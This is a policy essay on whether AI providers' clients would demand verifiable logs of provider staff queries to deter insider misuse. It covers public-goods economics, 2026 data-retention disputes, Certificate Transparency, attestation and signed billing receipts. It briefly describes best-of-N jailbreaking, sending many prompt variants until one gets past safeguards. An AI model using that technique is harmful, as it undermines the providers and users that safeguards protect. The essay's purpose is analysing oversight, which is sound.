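### Why a single client has little to gain

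The insurer's claims program has both the letter and the summary, so the insurer can record its own queries, and proof that the provider also records them adds little. It has no way to record what the provider's executives ask the model. Stopping an executive from planning a coup or a fraud would protect the insurer, but it would equally protect the insurer's competitors and people who have never used the model.

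Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Everyone receives it whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each person has a reason to leave the paying to others. Here are some invented figures for one year:

```
cost to the insurer of switching provider               $120,000
value to the insurer of having receipts                   $5,000
risk from another readable copy of its letters           $10,000
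value to all clients of less insider misuse         $500 million
number of clients                                         50,000
chance that losing the insurer changes
the provider's mind                                   1 in 1,000
```

If the clients share the benefit of less misuse equally, the insurer's part is $10,000. Its expected result from moving to a provider that offers proof is

```
5,000 - 10,000 + (10,000 / 1,000) - 120,000 = -$124,990
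```

The insurer would lose $115,000 by leaving, even if its departure were certain to persuade the old provider to offer the proof. Leaving wouldn't protect the insurer either, because a coup planned with the old provider's model would affect it wherever it bought its summaries.

The 50,000 clients could do much better by threatening to leave together. If the provider gave in, nobody would have to switch. The clients would gain $500 million from less misuse and $250 million from receipts, but lose $500 million through the extra copies, for a net gain of $250 million. A log that held only hashes would remove most of that loss and bring the net gain close to $750 million. But no single client has a reason to start, and the provider could reasonably treat one client's threat as a bluff.

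Whether a client would refuse depends mostly on how much it would lose by switching. If two providers offered equally good models at the same price and only one could prove that it logs queries, the insurer might well choose that one. But this preference would be mild, and a provider with a clearly better model could ignore it.

### What customers objected to in 2026

In 2026, clients pressed Anthropic to keep less of their data. The dispute began in June with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which made zero data retention unavailable for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, as an example of the misuse the rule was meant to catch. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already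 kept.

Anthropic promised the affected organisations that only a small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log would record each time they did. Clients have a direct interest in that log because it records access to their data. To be sure the log was complete, they would need much the same evidence as an outsider checking a log of staff queries.

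Within a day, Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, Babu reported for Reuters on 10 June, citing The Verge. The concern was about customer data and confidential information. According to The Free Press Journal, the block applied to internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and employees could still use other Claude models, which kept zero data retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and that many businesses also declined to use the model.

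Others supported the rule, at least in public. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the company's help page from the launch, quotes approving statements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose those quotations, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought.

Anthropic had predicted in its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it reaffirmed zero data retention for approved business customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking for misuse without OpenAI seeing their prompts. Its consumer plans, like Anthropic's, were not included.

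The next day Sophia, also at Reuters, reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. A source told Reuters that the change had been in preparation for months, so OpenAI's offer can't have been the only cause, though it may have affected the timing.

Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, around the start of September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customer pressure and says banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Its title overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models released as late as November, still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period. Eligible customers can have zero data retention for their own internal applications, but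 only as a temporary step towards the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

More restrictions were reported after that announcement. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) gives three examples from 14 September. Palantir, a data-analysis company, wanted irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention before it offered Anthropic's models through its software. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Meanwhile, Microsoft was using such worries to sell isolated cloud environments and its own AI products.

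These companies feared that a provider might misuse their intellectual property. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* describes rising "paranoia" that OpenAI or Anthropic could learn from that property, though both say they do not train on customers' data by default. OpenAI came under similar suspicion even though it had kept zero data retention, so the retention rule cannot explain all of the distrust.

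Anthropic opened the new system as a public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) uses a more accurate verb than "drops", because the record still exists and only its holder has changed. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers set the access rules and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations.

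### Who holds the record

The outcome suggests that most of these customers objected much more to the provider holding their text than to logging itself. Under the new system, automated software still searches a full record of their prompts and replies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, said the bank had helped to shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them".

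The reasons customers gave Anthropic fit this reading. A business that lets another company hold its sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may see some documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so any human reviewer has to come from the business itself. Many of these businesses have long monitored their own staff for insider risk and wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

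Courts and governments are another worry. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related ideas.

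Customers also kept buying from Anthropic. Microsoft, Nvidia and Booz Allen limited only one model or certain kinds of work, and none of the three stopped doing business with Anthropic. Other businesses can buy Fable 5 through Microsoft's cloud. Businesses that had never arranged zero data retention had nothing new to object to, and Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with 30-day retention as the default.

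The dispute shows that large customers can change a leading provider's policy in about three months when their own data is at stake, but it is poor evidence that they would do the same to obtain a log of what the provider's staff ask. Willing lists questions buyers should ask a provider, including what it retains, whether any human can see it, who controls the keys and which jurisdictions' authorities can get access to the machines, but none about how the provider's own employees use the model. A provider that offered to prove it kept readable copies of every prompt would be advertising what these customers had objected to.

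### Where software already refuses

Some clients already refuse servers that lack the right evidence. The best example is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. The authority that issues a certificate submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time. The website presents these timestamps when a browser connects. If they are missing, browsers such as Chrome and Safari show an error instead of the page.

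Someone has to decide which logs are acceptable. Apple accepts a certificate log only if its operator shows every party the same version and keeps the log available 99% of the time. The log must add each certificate within 24 hours, or within one minute if it uses a newer standard. After acceptance, Apple's devices wait at least 74 days before relying on the log, and Apple can retire it if it breaks the rules. An outside body would have to do similar work for a log of AI queries. A 24-hour delay would be far too long for that log, since an executive might have finished making queries by then.

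Apple's devices are even stricter with Private Cloud Compute and encrypt a request only for servers running listed software. The solstone journal sends nothing to its developers' machine if any check fails, and jer and extro say it doesn't fall back to another service. The journal also refuses processors whose firmware is older than a set minimum. It doesn't yet check a public log. The developers plan to add one outside their control but have set no date.

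These examples have several things in common that proof of query logging currently lacks.

| | Who decides to refuse | What happens after a refusal | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | A few browser makers | The site's owner gets a logged certificate | Protection from impostor sites |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | The device can use another server | Private requests |
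| solstone | The app's developers | The user can run the same model on a newer computer | A private journal |
| Proof of query logging | Each client separately | The client looks for a provider with proof and finds none | Little beyond a receipt |

In the first three cases, software performs the check every time, so nobody has to weigh the downsides before opening a web page or writing in a journal. One company decides for all its users, most of whom never learn of the decision. If the insurer's staff had to approve each refusal by hand, they would probably let the letter through when they were busy.

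The Apple and solstone examples do not show customers refusing an independent supplier. Apple writes the software on its devices and also runs Private Cloud Compute, and solstone's developers likewise control both the client and the service, so each is imposing the requirement on itself. Browser makers, by contrast, imposed Certificate Transparency on websites and certificate authorities that they did not own. They could do so because compliance takes little effort. The authority handles the logging, and a website's owner usually has to do nothing.

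### How many clients choose attested services now?

Traffic on OpenRouter gives a rough idea of demand for attestation. Miller estimates that providers that run models in TEEs carry 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day:

```
0.005 × 25 trillion = 125 billion tokens a day, at most
```

Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day before OpenRouter stopped sending it work in November. That would have been 0.16% to 0.30% of the total, so a large part of the attested traffic depended on one supplier.

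The figure could be too high or too low as a measure of demand. OpenRouter can choose the provider, so some requests to Phala may have come from people who only wanted a model that was cheap or available. Clients who care a great deal about attestation might buy directly from an attested provider, since an intermediary is one more party to consider. The services that openly sell attestation mostly run open models, so a client who wants the most capable model may have had no attested version to choose. OpenAI's Private Inference could change that if it moves beyond its current test.

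Even allowing for all this, the share is small, and it measures demand for privacy. No comparable figure exists for proof of logging, because no major service sells such proof. A reasonable guess is that fewer clients would pay for evidence about other people's queries than for evidence that their own are private.

### Could bills give clients a reason of their own?

Even an insurer that does not care about coups wants its bill to be accurate. Providers charge by the token, and many models produce hidden reasoning tokens that the client pays for but never sees. The insurer can tell from its own records how many letters it sent, but not whether a summary took 900 hidden tokens or 300.

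*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that buy from providers through a broker, a service that chooses which provider handles each call. In its example, a user authorises two calls to a model, one to draft a report summary and one to check it. The program running the agent could add a third call. The broker could charge for the authorised model while using a cheaper one, and the provider could inflate the token count.

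Signed receipts alone do not solve this. Suppose the draft costs 6 cents and the check costs 2. A dishonest broker could submit the draft's receipt twice and omit the check's. Both entries would have valid signatures and add up to the 12 cents billed, but the user should have paid 8.

Du and colleagues' system, TokenProv, compares the whole bill with the history of calls. The user first signs an authorisation that sets limits on spending, tokens and the number of attempts. Each time one party passes a call to the next, both sign a record of the handover. An auditor then counts the receipts for each call *c*:

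```
receipts for c = 1   if the records show that the provider accepted c
receipts for c = 0   otherwise
```

The double-billed example fails because the draft has two receipts and the check has none. A party that kept a signed handover can also give it directly to the auditor, which can reveal a call that the broker left off the bill. Finally, the auditor recalculates each charge from the token counts and the agreed prices and accepts the bill only if the total matches.

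The token counts need better evidence than the provider's signature, and TokenProv allows two kinds. The provider can run the metering in a TEE, so that attested software ties the count to the actual run of the model. Or it can commit to the necessary data in the receipt and produce a cryptographic proof later if an audit requires one. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proofs cut the delay the protocol added for the user from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

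The ordinary overhead was also modest. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput on five models and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. Results above 100% presumably reflect variation between runs. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in the tests, even though each had valid signatures.

This gives clients a private reason to want receipts, and perhaps attestation too. If receipts prevent a 1% overcharge, the insurer that spends $500,000 a year on queries saves $5,000, as in the earlier example. That would not cover a switch costing $120,000. A client spending $20 million would save $200,000 at the same rate, enough to justify having its lawyers ask for receipts in the next contract.

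Lawsuits could give clients another reason to insist on proof. Suppose the model's summary leaves out a key fact, the insurer rejects the policyholder's claim and the policyholder sues. The insurer can produce its saved copy of the summary, but the policyholder may say the insurer edited it. A receipt with a matching hash would answer that and make it hard for the provider to deny having sent the summary. One such case might involve far more money than a year of small billing errors. Some providers would be wary of giving clients such evidence against them, and an insurer with embarrassing queries might not want receipts either.

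Neither reason would lead the insurer to demand proof that the provider logs its insiders' queries. The insurer needs only a signed statement about its own exchange for a lawsuit, and a complete account of its own calls to check a bill. A missing entry would normally save it money, so it has little financial reason to look for gaps. Du and colleagues' guarantees also depend on the records someone submits to the auditor. If an executive queries the model on a private server, the people on both sides of every handover work for the executive, and nobody receives a bill.

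Billing could still make complete logging cheaper to add. A provider that already ran attested metering on its public stack, with a receipt for each call, would have most of what it needed to log every query there. It might then extend that logging to staff accounts for little extra money, if someone gave it a reason to.

### What would make refusal more likely?

Individual clients won't refuse a provider that offers no proof, but the software they connect through could refuse by default. Most programs reach a model through a library, ready-made code that handles the connection. If a popular library checked for receipts and stopped when they were missing, its maintainers would be deciding for thousands of clients, much as browser makers do. But the largest providers write the official libraries for their own models and have no obvious reason to make them refuse. Independent libraries and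 gateways are better candidates. One gateway, OpenRouter, has already turned providers away on behalf of all its users, when it disconnected them after the November breaches.

If a library rejected every major provider tomorrow, developers would mostly turn off the check or use another library. It would be better for the library to show a warning at first, and to refuse providers only once several good ones offered receipts. Clients of the remaining providers would then have real alternatives and could switch much more easily.

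A few large buyers could also act together, and they would need fewer members than one might expect. Suppose that attested logging costs a provider $40 million a year and that it earns a 30% margin on each client:

```
client paying $20 million a year:   $6 million margin,   7 clients exceed the cost
client paying $500,000 a year:      $150,000 margin,   267 clients exceed the cost
```

Seven large banks could credibly threaten to leave if they had another provider to switch to, but 267 insurers would have trouble organizing. The banks can already coordinate through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large US banks. Anthropic designed its new safeguards partly with the center, and its consultations covered a quarter of the Fortune 100. The center could ask that an outside auditor hold a log of staff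 queries. Its lawyers would have to consider competition law before members agreed to boycott a provider, and a shared purchasing standard might be safer.

Each bank would still be tempted to keep using the best model and leave the others to insist on proof. But banks might care more than most clients about what a provider's insiders do, since a fraud or a political crisis could hurt them badly. They are also used to paying for controls on their own staff, so the idea would need little explanation.

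Removing readable content from the log would make either route easier. If the log held only hashes, or text encrypted under keys the provider does not hold, clients would lose little by having their queries in it. TokenProv is a useful model because its shared ledger anchors the records while the private text stays in separate storage. Hiding the text would remove a reason for clients to object to logging, but it would not give them a reason to insist on proof of it.

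If clients come to refuse such a provider, it will probably happen indirectly. Large clients would ask for receipts to check their bills, libraries would begin to verify the receipts by default, and a provider that didn't issue them would start to lose business. Those clients could then fairly say that they refuse providers that do not prove logging, but the proof would cover only their own calls and perhaps the public stack. A regulator, a liability insurer or a cloud host could refuse to deal with the provider on broader grounds, and could ask about machines that no client ever contacts.
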